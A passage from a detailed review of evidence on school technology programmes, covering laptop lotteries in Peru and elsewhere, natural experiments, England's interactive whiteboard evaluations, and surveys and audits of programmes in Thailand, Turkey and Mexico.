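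The distortion is probably small. Between 2009 and 2016, when the second-grade examinations were held, the winning schools had on average about 0.87 more laptops per pupil than the losing schools. If the effect is proportional to the number of laptops, a difference of one laptop per pupil would have an effect about 1.15 times as large, which would raise the highest plausible gain in mathematics from 0.05 to about 0.06 SD.

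The calculation's weak point is its assumption that benefits are proportional to the number of laptops. By 2013 about four in five losing schools had at least one of the laptops, so if most of the benefit came from the first few shared machines, the comparison would miss it. The results from 2009 and 2010 count against this, because losing schools then had almost no laptops and the estimates for mathematics were still negative, at −0.05 and −0.11 SD. Cueto and colleagues also checked that their findings hold for those early years.

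### Trials in Lima, Colombia and Beijing

One Laptop per Child also expected children to learn with the machines at home. Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues tested this in Lima in 2011 (*Home Computers and Child Outcomes*, 2013). They held a public lottery for four laptops in each class at 14 low-performing primary schools, giving out about 1,000 in all, and used 14 similar schools as a further comparison. They also offered winners two-hour training sessions on seven Saturdays, which about half attended.

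About five months later, winners used a computer at home for 19 minutes a day more than the others, mostly for games, though the laptops' records showed that use declined over time. Winners were less likely to have read a book, story or magazine the day before. They were better at using the programme's laptop, by almost 0.9 standard deviations, but no better at using Windows or the internet. The journal version, *One Laptop per Child at Home* (2015), also reports that winners did no better in school achievement and that their teachers thought they made less effort. The trial did not test the whole of the original plan, because only four children in a class had a laptop and they could not use it in a classroom where every child had one. A later experiment in Lima, described in Malamud, Cueto and colleagues' *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (2018), supplied high-speed internet along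 with the laptops. Cueto and colleagues report that it too had no short-term effect on achievement. In the United States, Robert Fairlie and Jonathan Robinson gave computers to secondary pupils by lottery and found no change in their grades or test scores.

A common explanation for these results is that teachers needed more help. Colombia's Computers for Education programme placed refurbished donated computers in schools and gave teachers 20 months of training, compared with one week in Peru, especially in using the computers to teach Spanish. Barrera-Osorio and Linden (2009), in *The use and misuse of computers in education*, assigned 97 schools by lottery to the programme or a comparison group in 2006 and returned two years later. Schools in the programme then had 13.4 computers on average, against 5.1 in the others, but their pupils did no better in Spanish or mathematics.

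The surveys suggest why. According to *The Use and Misuse of Computers in Education*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, only 3–4% of pupils in either group used computers in language lessons. Teachers used them to teach computing instead. The training evidently did not change what most teachers did, although the estimates are less secure because 37% of pupils had left the sample by the second survey. The result shows that a long course on its own can fail to bring computers into ordinary lessons, but it does not prove that training is useless, since nobody tested computers with and without it.

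The exception is a trial in Beijing schools for the children of migrant workers. Mo, Swinnen and colleagues (2013, *Can One-to-One Computing Narrow the Digital Divide and the Educational Gap*) gave laptops to half of 300 third-graders in 13 schools. After six months, the children with laptops were 0.17 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.33 SD ahead in computer skills, and they watched less television. Unlike in Peru, the researchers had loaded the laptops with learning software and given each child an hour's practice with it, according to the project page, also titled *One Laptop Per Child*. The trial was small, but its result fits better with the others if the software, not the laptop, produced the gain.

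### Devices and learning software

*Does computer-assisted learning improve learning outcomes?* (Lai, Luo and colleagues, 2015) reports another experiment in Beijing migrant schools, in which pupils used mathematics software in extra sessions outside normal school hours. Their scores rose by 0.15 SD, almost the same as the gain from personal laptops loaded with learning software, and they did not need a laptop each. Beuermann and colleagues drew a similar lesson from Peru, and their brief recommends software that follows the curriculum and adapts to each pupil's level, which schools could run in a computer room.

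Cueto and colleagues cite a dozen or so trials of particular learning platforms and conclude that the results are more positive than those for devices, especially when pupils used the software after school, which gave them extra teaching time. They describe the evidence on software used within the normal timetable as much thinner. The record is also mixed. Cristia and colleagues reviewed the trials available in 2012 and found gains in some but not others. The economists' article *One Laptop Per Child* lists a 2008 experiment in India by Leigh Linden, one of the researchers in the Colombian trial, among those with negative effects.

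The extra time makes these gains hard to interpret. Suppose a school adds two hours a week of mathematics practice on computers and scores rise by 0.15 SD. Either the software or the extra practice time may have caused the rise. To separate them, a trial needs a third group that does two extra hours with pencil and paper. Without that group, a ministry can conclude that the package works, but not whether the computers were worth paying for.

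The contrast with the laptop programmes holds despite this problem. Software sessions have a set subject, time and level of exercise, and someone checks that they take place. Peru's laptop programme had none of these features. Cristia and colleagues noted that the laptops carried little software directly linked to mathematics or language, and that teachers had no clear instructions on which activities to use for which part of the curriculum.

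### Natural experiments

Most countries that bought computers for children never held a lottery, so researchers there have relied on natural experiments, each with its own weakness.

Romania's government gave poor families a €200 voucher towards a home computer if their income fell below a fixed limit. Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches used regression discontinuity, comparing families just below the limit with families just above it. These families were probably very similar, so a sudden jump in children's results at the limit must come from the voucher. According to Beuermann and colleagues' summary of the study, a year later children in families with vouchers had lower school grades but better computer skills and higher scores on cognitive tests. The method gives a credible answer only for families near the limit. The computers were also used at home, with no teacher involved, and school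 grades depend partly on teachers' judgement.

In Uruguay the comparison rests on the delivery schedule. de Melo, Machado and Miranda (2014), in *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning*, knew the exact date on which each child in their sample received a laptop, so they could count the days each had owned one. They then compared every pupil with his or her own earlier scores:

score = the pupil's usual level + the change common to all pupils + b × days with a laptop + chance

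The pupil's usual level accounts for whatever stays fixed about a child, such as family background, and b is the effect of one more day with a laptop. The economists found no effect on mathematics or reading in the programme's first two years. An earlier study by Machado and three other colleagues had found gains in both subjects, but it covered only 27 schools with laptops. The later study deserves more weight because it has exact delivery dates, although it still assumes that early and late regions would have improved in parallel without laptops.

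Maria Lucia Yanguas followed Uruguayan children for longer. *Technology and Educational Choices* (2020) compares children young enough to receive a laptop at school with slightly older ones who missed out. Cueto and colleagues report that she found no effect on secondary school enrolment, graduation or entry to higher education. Among those who reached university, she found some movement from science and technology courses towards the social sciences, the opposite of what many advocates hoped for. Cohorts a few years apart can differ in other ways, for instance if the economy was stronger when the younger ones left school. Her separate study of Argentina found that more pupils passed their year and finished secondary school after gaining computers and internet access, so the natural experiments do not all agree.

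Sweden's schools and municipalities chose when to start one-to-one programmes. In *A laptop for every child?*, Caroline Hall, Martin Lundin and Kristina Sibbmark (2021) asked schools when they had started and compared changes in their pupils' results with changes in schools that had not yet begun. Average scores in mathematics and language did not change. There were some signs of weaker mathematics results among pupils whose parents had less education, similar to the hint from Peru, a much poorer country. The study's weakness is that results in schools that chose to start early may already have been on a different trend.

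Spain's Escuela 2.0 programme, launched in 2009, allows a rougher comparison between the regions that took part and Madrid and Valencia, which stayed out. Any other reform in those two regions during the same years would look like an effect of the laptops. Daniel Feliciano, Laura López-Torres and Daniel Santín (2021) evaluated the programme using production frontiers, which measure efficiency as how far a school falls short of the best results achieved with similar resources. A school that receives laptops and keeps the same scores can look less efficient, so the results cannot be converted into the SD gains of the other studies.

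### School internet in Peru

The strongest contrary evidence also comes from Peru, and from the same second-grade examinations. Leah Lakdawala, Eduardo Nakasone and Kevin Kho (2023) studied state primary schools that gained internet access in different years. They used an event study, which compares schools by the number of years before or after connection. If scores in connected and unconnected schools followed similar trends before connection and diverged afterwards, the internet is a plausible cause. Cueto and colleagues cite this study's gains of 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five.

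Defenders of school technology had predicted gains that grow over several years, and a trial lasting one or two years could miss most of such a benefit. But teachers in the ten-year laptop trial had just as long, and it found no such growth. Both findings can be true because Peru's laptop schools were mostly offline. Even by 2019, fewer than one in five of the comparison schools had internet, and the laptop schools had little more. Cueto and colleagues suggest that the internet may offer benefits that a laptop does not, and they also mention differences in context and method as possible explanations.

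The connected schools were not chosen by lottery. Connection probably came first to places with better roads, phone networks or local government, and those places may have improved faster for other reasons. Similar trends before connection make that explanation less likely but cannot rule it out, particularly for other changes that began at about the same time as connection. Only a lottery for school internet could settle the question, and the Lima lottery covered home internet and short-term results.

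| Setting | What pupils received | Comparison | Mathematics and language | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Peru, 15 months | Laptop each | Schools that lost the lottery | No effect; gains above 0.11 SD ruled out | Cristia and colleagues |
| Rural Peru, 2009–16 | Laptop each | Schools that lost the lottery | No effect; gains above 0.05 and 0.03 SD ruled out | Cueto and colleagues |
| Lima | Laptop for home | Pupils who lost the lottery | No effect | *One Laptop per Child at Home* |
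| Colombia | Shared computers, trained teachers | Schools that lost the lottery | No effect | Barrera-Osorio and Linden |
| Beijing | Laptop with learning software | Pupils who lost the lottery | +0.17 SD in mathematics | Mo and colleagues |
| Uruguay | Laptop each | Pupils who received theirs later | No effect in two years | de Melo and colleagues |
| Romania | Voucher for a home computer | Families just above the income limit | Lower school grades | Beuermann and colleagues |
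| Peru | School internet | Schools not connected at the time | +0.02–0.03 SD after one year, +0.06–0.11 SD after five | Cueto and colleagues |

### Agreement and blind spots

Lotteries and natural experiments mostly agree that pupils given laptops without a set programme of lessons learned to use the machines but did not measurably improve in mathematics or reading. The Peruvian lottery could have missed an effect if schools that lost it also had laptops. The Uruguayan study could mislead if results were already changing at different rates in the regions that got laptops early and late. Because these sources of error are different, they are unlikely to have produced the same wrong answer in both studies.

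Randomised trials and natural experiments both measure a programme as its government ran it. Peru's results are for laptops without internet, in small and very poor schools, with a week of training for some teachers. They don't show what the same laptops would have done with good software and regular support. The surveys suggest possible causes of what went wrong, such as low use in lessons, but these remain guesses because teachers were not randomly assigned to use laptops heavily.

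These studies did not test for some of the promised benefits, such as Papert's hope that children would learn to think about their own thinking. Nobody has yet followed the children of the Peruvian lottery into work. The oldest group reached university age only in 2019, and just 6% of those in schools that lost the lottery enrolled on time, too few for a reliable comparison of what they studied.

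Comparisons between schools also miss anything that changes for all of them at once. If a national programme had led publishers to write better textbooks, or persuaded parents everywhere that school was worth the effort, winning and losing schools would have gained equally, and comparing them would not reveal the gain. This matters most in Uruguay, where every state primary school had laptops by the end of 2009. For children who started school after that, there is no similar group without laptops.

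## Interactive whiteboards in England: three official evaluations

Schools in England got the new technology almost as quickly as schools in Uruguay. The share of English primary schools with no interactive whiteboard fell from 37% in 2004 to 6% by July 2005, according to Somekh and colleagues. The government paid for research on the boards, and three university teams reported their findings between 2005 and 2007. One found a small gain that had disappeared a year later, one found no effect, and one found gains of up to five months of schooling in mathematics.

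### The pilot and the money

The pilot began in autumn 2002. The Primary National Strategy, the government's programme for raising standards in literacy and mathematics, put boards in Year 5 and Year 6 classes (ages 9 to 11) in six local authorities, including Cumbria, Wakefield and the London borough of Lewisham. Each authority had 12 to 15 pilot schools, and most of their teachers started using the boards in early 2003. A full-time specialist supported about 20 teachers in each area, far more help than Peru's teachers got with their laptops.

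The government announced money for whiteboards before the pilot had finished. *The Interactive Whiteboards, Pedagogy and Pupil Performance Evaluation* (Moss, Jewitt and colleagues, 2007) dates the first announcement, for London's secondary schools, to November 2003. At an education technology show in London in January 2004, the education secretary, Charles Clarke, announced £25 million for whiteboards (Shaw and Lepkowska, *Chalk hits the dust*). That April he told parliament that the total was £50 million over two financial years and that he expected more than 18,000 classrooms to benefit (Hansard, 2004), which is about £2,800 per classroom. Clarke also said that every secondary classroom would get a board, but then admitted that this was only an aspiration (Tes, *White board pledge scotched*).

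Researchers evaluated two parts of this expansion: the £10 million grant for primary schools and a scheme to equip at least one mathematics, science or English department in every London secondary school.

Schools installed most of the new primary boards in the summer and early autumn of 2004. The pilot's final report, *Embedding ICT In The Literacy And Numeracy Strategies* (Higgins, Falzon and colleagues, 2005), came out the following April. Its most important finding came from tests that pupils took months after ministers had announced the money. In a chapter of *Interactive Whiteboards for Education*, Higgins (2010) recalls that teachers' enthusiasm and early data had convinced policymakers before the final test results were available. Somekh and colleagues nevertheless described the initiative as a model in which the government runs a pilot, plans national supply, and goes ahead if the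 pilot succeeds.

### A gain in 2003 that had gone by 2004

Higgins and colleagues, at Newcastle University, compared national test results at age 11 in 67 pilot schools and 55 other schools in the same authorities. The pilot schools had not been chosen by lottery and were already about five percentage points above the national average, so the researchers picked comparison schools with similar results in 2002. They also checked that the two groups were alike in size, attendance and the share of pupils with special educational needs.

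When pupils in the pilot schools took the first tests in May 2003, they had used the boards for about five months. They scored 0.10 SD higher in mathematics and 0.11 SD higher in science, but the difference in English, 0.04 SD, was not significant. In 2004 the differences were 0.00 SD in mathematics, −0.03 in science and 0.02 in English. Most of the pupils tested that year had been in Year 5 when the boards arrived, so they had used them for about 16 months.

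The share of pupils reaching Level 4, the government's target for 11-year-olds, followed a similar course. In mathematics, the share in the pilot schools rose from 78.0% in 2002 to 79.1%, then fell to 78.1%. In the comparison schools, it fell from 77.3% to 76.7%, then rose to 79.0%.

Higgins and colleagues suggested that the early gain was a novelty effect, but it may also have been chance. They tested its significance as though the 5,000 or so pupils were independent, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 SD. The formula used earlier for trials, which allows for similarities within a school, gives about 0.075 SD with 122 schools, about 40 pupils tested in each and 15% of the variation in scores lying between schools. The 95% interval for mathematics in 2003 then runs from −0.05 to +0.25 SD, which includes zero. The true margin is probably somewhat narrower because the researchers matched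 schools on earlier results. The same margin applies to 2004, so the second-year null result does not rule out a gain of 0.10 SD.

Some comparison schools had probably bought their own boards by then, since 63% of English primary schools had at least one in 2004. That would have reduced any difference between the groups, as the laptops in Peru's losing schools did.

The evaluators also reported that the boards might help low attainers in English. The share of pupils below Level 4 fell significantly in pilot schools, from 16.5% to 13.8%, and not significantly in comparison schools, from 16.1% to 14.4%. But the two falls differ by only about one percentage point, and the boards may not have caused that difference even though only the first fall was significant. In science, the share of low attainers rose in pilot schools and barely changed in comparison schools.

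Researchers observed 184 lessons and found that the boards changed teaching. After a year of use, teachers with boards asked more open questions and pupils gave longer answers, both of which other researchers have linked to effective teaching. Group work fell by more than seven minutes in a lesson of about an hour. Of 68 teachers interviewed, 99% believed that the boards improved pupils' motivation and 85% expected attainment to rise. The interviews took place between December 2003 and March 2004, just before the tests in which pilot schools did no better than the others.

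### London secondary schools after one year

Moss and colleagues, at the Institute of Education in London, needed to know which pupils had been taught in rooms with interactive whiteboards, so they asked schools for their timetables. An upgrade to the timetabling software that many schools used had wiped the records. This left the researchers with just over 30 schools, 9% of those in London, and about 9,000 pupils.

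They used results at ages 14 and 16 in mathematics, science and English to test whether pupils' progress had improved more between 2004 and 2005 where the number of boards per pupil had risen more. They found no evidence of an effect in either direction. Unlike the Newcastle method, comparing a department with its own earlier results removes lasting differences between keen schools and others. However, it cannot remove the effect of a new head or a change of staff in the same year, and 30 schools are too few to rule out a modest gain.

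The researchers were not surprised by this result so early in the policy. Their explanation is plausible, because 2004–05 was the first year in which the departments were fully equipped, and the scheme had included no money for training. But the same explanation could be given for any disappointing first-year result, and only a later follow-up could have tested it.

Moss and colleagues also studied 27 classes of 13- and 14-year-olds in nine departments that they had chosen for being fully equipped and able to use the boards well. Even there, practice varied widely. In lower-ability classes, teachers often called pupils up to the board one at a time, which could slow the lesson for everyone else. Some pupils just watched as more and more material passed across the screen, and any boost to motivation seemed short-lived. They could not tell whether a whiteboard had more potential than a data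 projector with a few accessories. A trial like the one in Costa Rica, which gave different classes the same curriculum with different equipment, could have compared the two.

### Primary schools and months of exposure

Somekh and colleagues, at Manchester Metropolitan University, struggled to find classes without whiteboards because schools had bought so many of their own. Only eight of the first 57 classes in the analysis had none. The government extended the contract, and the researchers added schools in two more local authorities where pupils had used boards little or not at all. Their final sample of 11-year-olds had 4,116 pupils in 172 classes at 97 schools, from two cohorts that took national tests in 2005 and 2006. They also studied 3,156 seven-year-olds.

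They did not simply compare classes with and without boards. They recorded how many months each class had had access to one, which averaged 16 months and reached a maximum of 55, and estimated

test score = a starting level for the pupil's group + b × months of access + adjustments for the pupil's background + chance

The model had a separate value of b for each of six groups of pupils, boys and girls with low, average or high results at age seven. It adjusted for term of birth, special needs and eligibility for free school meals, a common marker of poverty. It also allowed for pupils in the same class resembling each other, which the pilot's main comparison did not.

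In mathematics, high-attaining boys made about five months of extra progress over two years with an interactive whiteboard. High-attaining girls gained almost three and a half months, though this result was just short of statistical significance. Boys of average attainment gained nearly three months and girls of average attainment two and a half, while low attainers gained nothing. Gains were larger when the 2006 cohort was analysed alone, and low attainers seemed to benefit too, though not significantly. The researchers concluded that teachers need about two years to build a whiteboard into their teaching.

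Results in the other subjects were less consistent. In science, the two cohorts together showed no significant effect, but low-attaining boys in 2006, of whom there were only 182, appeared to gain seven and a half months. English results were inconclusive. Among seven-year-olds, low-attaining boys appeared to gain almost seven months in science in the first cohort and to lose almost seven in the second. High-attaining girls lost 4.4 months in mathematics in one year's data and gained 4.75 in the next. Teachers' growing experience might explain the girls' improvement, but not the boys' decline.

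Chance probably explains some of these reversals. The analysis includes roughly 160 estimates, one for each combination of group, subject and cohort. If whiteboards had no effect, about eight estimates would pass the 5% significance test by chance. Somekh and colleagues single out eight that passed, one of them a loss. This check is rough because many of the estimates overlap. The mathematics findings deserve more confidence than the rest. Half of the significant results were in mathematics, and chance would produce a result as strong as the five months found for high-attaining boys only about twice in a thousand tries.

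### How researchers calculate months of progress

England's national curriculum sorted attainment into levels, each worth six points. Officials expected pupils to move up one level every two years, so one point represented four months of progress. If the model estimates that a high-attaining boy scores 0.052 points more for each month his class has had a whiteboard, he gains about 1.25 points over 24 months, or five months of progress. The two and a half months for girls of average attainment represent 0.625 points.

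"Five months" is easier for a ministry to grasp than 1.25 points, but the conversion assumes that a point represents the same amount of learning for every child, at every age and in every subject. It also presents an average as though every pupil had progressed a little. If pupils simply received the points for the level they reached, an average gain of 1.25 points would mean that about one boy in five moved up a whole level, which the conversion counts as two years of progress, and the other four stayed at the same level.

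The model also assumes that each month with a board adds the same amount. This conflicts with the researchers' own explanation that teachers need about two years to use a board well. If they do, most of the benefit should come late, and a straight line would describe it badly. Reporting effects in months also doesn't show how reliable each estimate is, whether it is the five-month gain in mathematics or the seven-month reversal among low-attaining boys.

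The gains of two and a half to five months are equal to about 0.15 to 0.29 standard deviations (SD), which is larger than the gain found after five years of internet access in Peruvian schools. This conversion uses the 2004 mathematics results from the pilot's comparison schools, where 19% of pupils finished below Level 4, 46% at Level 4 and 35% above it. If those below were all at Level 3 and those above were all at Level 5, the SD was about 4.3 points.

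### Why the answers differ

| Evaluation | Pupils | Time with boards | Comparison | Result in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues, 2003 tests | Age 11, 67 pilot schools | About 5 months | 55 matched schools | +0.10 SD |
| Higgins and colleagues, 2004 tests | Age 11, 67 pilot schools | About 16 months | 55 matched schools | 0.00 SD |
| Moss and colleagues | Ages 14 and 16, just over 30 London schools | First fully equipped year | The same schools a year earlier | No evidence of an effect |
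| Somekh and colleagues | Age 11, 97 schools | 16 months on average | Classes with less access or none | +2.5 to 5 months over two years for average and high attainers; none for low attainers |

The two primary studies conflict less than they appear to in this table. Averaged over all pupils, including the low attainers who gained nothing, the Manchester estimate for mathematics is perhaps 0.15 SD after two years, or 0.10 SD after 16 months. The pilot's 2004 estimate was zero, but with a margin of about 0.15 SD either way, the study was too small to rule out a gain of 0.10 SD.

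Pupils' ages and how often they used a board also matter. An English primary class normally spends most of the day in one room, and Somekh and colleagues had the impression that teachers left the boards on all day. A London teenager whose school had equipped only its science department would have used a board for a few lessons a week. Even if whiteboards worked equally well at both ages, those secondary pupils would have gained less, and in only one subject.

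The main difficulty with the Manchester result is that pupils' length of exposure to whiteboards may also reflect their school's other advantages. Nobody chose at random which schools got boards first, and a teacher with two years' whiteboard experience has often stayed in the job. A primary school with a settled staff, an energetic head and money to spare might have bought whiteboards in 2003, while one with three vacant posts and a deficit bought none. By 2006 the first school's pupils would have had about three years' exposure and the second's none, but the first school's pupils would probably have made faster progress even without the boards.

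The researchers adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and their results at age seven, which deals with part of this problem. But they sorted the earlier results into only three bands, so a school whose pupils were near the top of the middle band would seem to produce more progress than one whose pupils were near the bottom of it. Some of the low-exposure classes came from two other authorities, so any difference in teaching between those authorities and the original ones would look like an effect of whiteboards. The original schools had to complete two surveys to be included, which probably favoured well-organised schools. Somekh and colleagues found no sign that this had biased the sample in ability or attainment, though that does not rule out differences in staffing or leadership.

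The Uruguayan laptop study by de Melo and colleagues also used length of exposure, but there it depended on the government's delivery schedule. In England it depended mostly on decisions by schools and local authorities, and those decisions were probably related to how well the schools were run.

### Headlines, press releases and later reviews

The London study appeared in January 2007. Tes' *Whiteboards no help* reported that the boards had had no impact on children's achievement and that some pupils had become spectators. The London Evening Standard headlined its story "How £50m went to waste on a whiteboard". That was also the total Clarke had reported to parliament for all of England, including primary schools, so a study of 30 secondary schools in their first year could not show that the money had been wasted.

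The primary study received the opposite treatment. Becta, the government's agency for technology in education, published it in October 2007, and Manchester Metropolitan University issued a press release, *ICT boosts school attainment* (2007). The release reported gains of 2.5 to 5 months in mathematics for average and high attainers but did not mention that low attainers had gained nothing. It reported a gain of 2.5 months in English for low-attaining boys, but that result was for writing alone and was not statistically significant. Its science results came only from the second cohort. It included the 4.75 months that high-attaining seven-year-old girls in that cohort gained but omitted the 4.4 months that similar girls had lost a year earlier.

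Stephen Crowne, Becta's chief executive, welcomed the research as clear evidence of benefits to attainment. Becta had an interest in that conclusion because it had set up the contract through which schools could buy whiteboards at reduced prices. Somekh and colleagues also recommended considering whiteboards for every classroom in every primary school that wanted them. The pilot received less attention. The Digital Education Resource Archive's catalogue entry for the report by Higgins and colleagues includes the note "Short term, no distinctive findings."

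Higgins, one of the researchers, concluded in a 2010 review that the pilot's effect on tests had been very small and short-lived, and that other evaluations of whiteboards had found much the same. He observed that teachers had used the boards to deliver existing lessons, without any plan for how the technology might improve them. He also argued that a gain in the pilot could not have been credited to the boards, because schools had not been chosen by lottery, but that the lack of a gain strongly suggested the boards had no direct effect. The lack of a gain is weaker evidence than he claimed. Schools that volunteer for new technology may already be improving, but they may also be near the top with little room to improve, and the pilot schools were well above average.

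Gemma Moss and Carey Jewitt, two of the London researchers, looked back in the same book. Their *Policy, Pedagogy and Interactive Whiteboards* describes how many English schools had begun using whiteboards with little research on what good practice would look like, and how other countries were turning to England to learn from its experience. By then the average English primary school had 18 whiteboards, according to figures cited by Higgins (2010), who thought their rapid spread had made it impossible to find out quickly what they contributed to learning.

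## Surveys, usage figures, audits and costs

England's government at least commissioned research on test results. Most of the other governments reported opinion surveys and usage measures, which are counts of devices, log-ins or hours. These counts show how far people have taken up a technology, but not whether they have learned anything from it. Turkey's Ministry of National Education was still reporting this way in 2021, when it announced in *27 Thousand Tablets Delivered to Students in 27 Cities* that it had handed out about 700,000 tablets for distance education, beating a target of 500,000.

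### Thailand's national survey

In 2013, Thailand's National Statistical Office surveyed the tablet programme after its first year. A Bangkok Post editorial reported the main results but described the respondents only as "key participants", including teachers. Tablets were in use in 98.8% of classrooms nationwide. Teachers thought the tablets helped most with Thai and English, and their main complaint was that many teachers were still waiting for their own. The newspaper gave the first year a B, although it called the evidence on learning "entirely anecdotal".

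Sceptics had predicted that teachers would leave the tablets in their boxes, but the 98.8% figure indicates that few did. However, it counts a class that used the tablets for ten minutes of spelling practice a week the same as one that used them every morning. Pupils in Peru also used their laptops, but their scores did not change.

The teachers' opinions about Thai and English are harder to interpret. First-graders are learning to read, so nearly all improve during the year anyway, and teachers had hardly any classes without tablets to compare them with. When a government office asked, teachers in state schools may also have hesitated to criticise the prime minister's best-known promise. Even without that pressure, teachers' expectations are a poor guide. In England's whiteboard pilot, 85% of the teachers interviewed expected attainment to rise, but tests a few months later found no gain.

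Surveys are more reliable for faults, which people can see for themselves and have little reason to invent. Nearly 9% of the about 850,000 Thai tablets, or roughly 75,000, had broken screens, charging problems, or missing or wrong software. Many children moving up to second grade were still waiting for second-grade software when the government was about to supply another 1.63 million tablets.

### Turkish teachers and pupils

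The most useful early survey of Turkey's FATİH project was *The Use of Tablet PC and Interactive Board*, by Pamuk and colleagues, which covered 11 of the 52 pilot schools. The researchers gave teachers and pupils questionnaires, interviewed them and held focus groups. They also observed lessons, so they did not have to rely only on what people told them. Teachers and pupils liked the whiteboards but were sceptical about the tablets. The researchers judged the use of whiteboards promising, but found that tablets were used little and in some cases not at all.

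Karabacak (2016), in *Evaluation of Fatih Project in the Frame of Digital Divide*, was much more favourable. He concluded that the project had an important place in preventing a digital divide, the gap between people who have technology and can use it and people who don't or can't. He analysed answers from 301 ninth-graders at three high schools in the city of Sakarya where the government was about to distribute tablets. The pupils rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 24 statements about using a tablet and benefiting from it, once before the tablets arrived and again about a month afterwards. Their average rating rose from 3.07 to 3.52.

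The size of the rise is uncertain. Karabacak's averages for the two parts of the questionnaire each rose by less than 0.2, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rise of 0.45. A more basic problem is the wording of the statements. One was "I can use tablet comfortably whenever I need." Only 18% of the pupils owned a tablet at the first questionnaire, so most of the others could hardly agree with it. By the second questionnaire the government had given the pupils tablets, so the higher ratings partly reflect the delivery.

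Some of the rise probably reflects new skills, as in Peru, where pupils with laptops became much better at operating them. But Karabacak also treated the ratings as a sign that pupils had learned more, citing a publication's claim that using technology raises attainment. That assumes the effect an evaluation would have to measure. He had no comparison group and gave no test.

His most informative result is that about 70% of the pupils said they could not connect to the internet at school, while 88% had a connection at home. The ministry had supplied these schools with tablets.

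Later studies continued to collect opinions. For *FATİH Projesi ile Eğitimde Bilişim Teknolojilerinin Kullanımı*, Bozkuş and Karacabey interviewed ten project coordinators in Şanlıurfa province in 2016–17. The coordinators reported that schools had the equipment but teachers lacked adequate training. *An Investigation of High School Students' Perceptions about FATIH Project* (Kurtoglu Erden and Seferoglu, 2019) found that pupils at one pilot school in Ankara were generally satisfied with their tablets. Their reasons depended on what they used the tablets for, so a satisfied pupil might have liked having one for games or for homework.

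### What became of FATİH

FATİH was the largest item in Turkey's public investment in information technology from 2012 to 2014. Karabacak puts its budget at 803 million lira in 2012 and 1.4 billion in each of the next two years. By May 2017 tablet deliveries were far behind schedule, but Daily Sabah (2017) still described the original plan of one tablet for every pupil from grade 5 up. It also reported that another 298,000 whiteboards were on their way.

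Turkey's court of accounts, Sayıştay (2020), reported in its audit of the ministry for 2019 that all 432,288 whiteboards were in place, in 19,752 schools. It listed whiteboards, school networks and broadband as the three parts of the project's infrastructure and did not include tablets. The ministry's large distribution of tablets in early 2021 went to pupils who needed a device for distance education, a much narrower aim than a tablet for every pupil. In October 2025 an opposition member of parliament, Tanrıkulu (2025), wrote that many pupils still had no tablet, computer or internet connection.

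Sayıştay can examine whether a ministry's spending is lawful, its accounts are reliable and its internal controls work. Its auditors compared the lists of schools that had received each part of the project and found 6,059 schools with whiteboards but no network, or 30.6% of the schools with whiteboards. Another 1,498 had a network but no whiteboards. The court concluded that money spent on these 7,557 schools was lying idle, because the system needed all three parts, and that officials had not used data to match the parts. It advised the ministry to complete unfinished schools before starting new ones.

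"Idle" may overstate the problem, since a teacher can show slides or a film on a whiteboard without a network. The auditors did not visit lessons to see how many boards were in use.

Turkey does not appear to have published any official evaluation of whether FATİH raised attainment. Its parliament, newspapers and auditors have tracked the numbers of tablets, boards and connections for more than a decade, but none of these sources estimates what pupils learned from the technology.

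### Mexico's parliamentary inquiry

Mexico's politicians and auditors examined their programme more thoroughly. On 12 April 2007 the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, voted to create a subcommittee to investigate Enciclomedia, the whiteboard programme for grades 5 and 6, and provide a basis for decisions on its budget. The subcommittee could request documents and question officials, suppliers and researchers, but could not punish anyone. In its report that November, it asked the public prosecutor, the federal auditor and two ministries to pursue its findings.

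The education ministry had planned very little. The deputies found that it had not done the cost-benefit study that procurement law required. The federal auditor had already criticised the first phase, in 2004, because nobody had analysed the alternatives. Officials from the previous government told the deputies that the president's order to equip classrooms on a massive scale had rushed them into contracting companies through a structure parallel to the existing education authorities.

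The contracts bound the next government, because the ministry leased most of the equipment for five years, until 2010 or 2011. No study showed that leasing was cheaper than buying. Honouring the contracts for primary and secondary schools would cost 31,222 million pesos, more than three times the 9,412 million that Congress had allocated for 2005–07. The deputies expected the equipment to last about five years, so it would be nearly worn out by the time the ministry owned it. The ministry also had only limited rights to the software, and pupils and parents could not use it on their own computers.

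Five of the eleven companies that bid won contracts, and each had varied its prices by about 10% between regions. The deputies thought the companies might have shared out the regions among themselves, and they asked for an investigation. The price differences alone do not prove collusion, because they could also reflect different costs, for instance where schools are remote.

The evidence on delivery was firmer. Suppliers should have installed 18,464 leased classrooms by December 2005, but the ministry had documents showing that only 7,287 existed. The responsible department spent 478 million pesos on Enciclomedia that year, out of a budget of 2,105 million. The ministry used the rest for other pressing expenses, including electricity bills, insurance and the completion of a public library.

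The deputies found less evidence about results because less existed. Researchers at Harvard and at a Mexican research centre had evaluated the programme in 2006 and thought it could help pupils learn if teachers used it well, but they had no conclusive evidence that it did, and their results varied greatly between classes. The programme's help desk was supposed to report on how well the equipment served teachers, but it had mostly recorded how many hours each machine was switched on. These records suited the contracts, under which the ministry paid suppliers for available equipment and fined them when it was unavailable, but they did not show whether anyone was teaching with it.

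The deputies recommended indicators of pupils' learning in mathematics, reading, writing and science, and regular outside evaluation. They wanted the classrooms kept running for the rest of the school year to protect the money already spent, and did not recommend closing the programme. The chamber had approved another 4,937 million pesos for 2008.

### Enciclomedia's replacement

The government cancelled the secondary-school version of Enciclomedia in 2007 because money was short and the teaching model did not suit that age group. It began moving the rest to a new programme, Habilidades Digitales para Todos (digital skills for everyone), which would update the existing classrooms and add internet connections. This time the ministry tested the idea in 17 secondary schools and then in 200 across the country before starting the programme in 2009.

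The programme did not run smoothly despite the pilots. In its performance audit for 2012, the Auditoría Superior de la Federación, the federal audit office, checked the ministry's results against its own targets, one of which was to equip and connect 155,000 more classrooms. The ministry reported reaching 3.3% of that target, or about 5,100 classrooms, but its database was too poor for the auditors to confirm even that. It reported reaching 102.37% of another target but could produce no documents to support the figure. Spending rose from 573 million pesos in 2010 to 5,091 million in 2011, then fell to 522 million in 2012 when the finance ministry held back most of the money. The auditors gave the programme a negative opinion. By then it was no longer in the 2013 budget, which instead introduced laptops for every pupil in grades 5 and 6.

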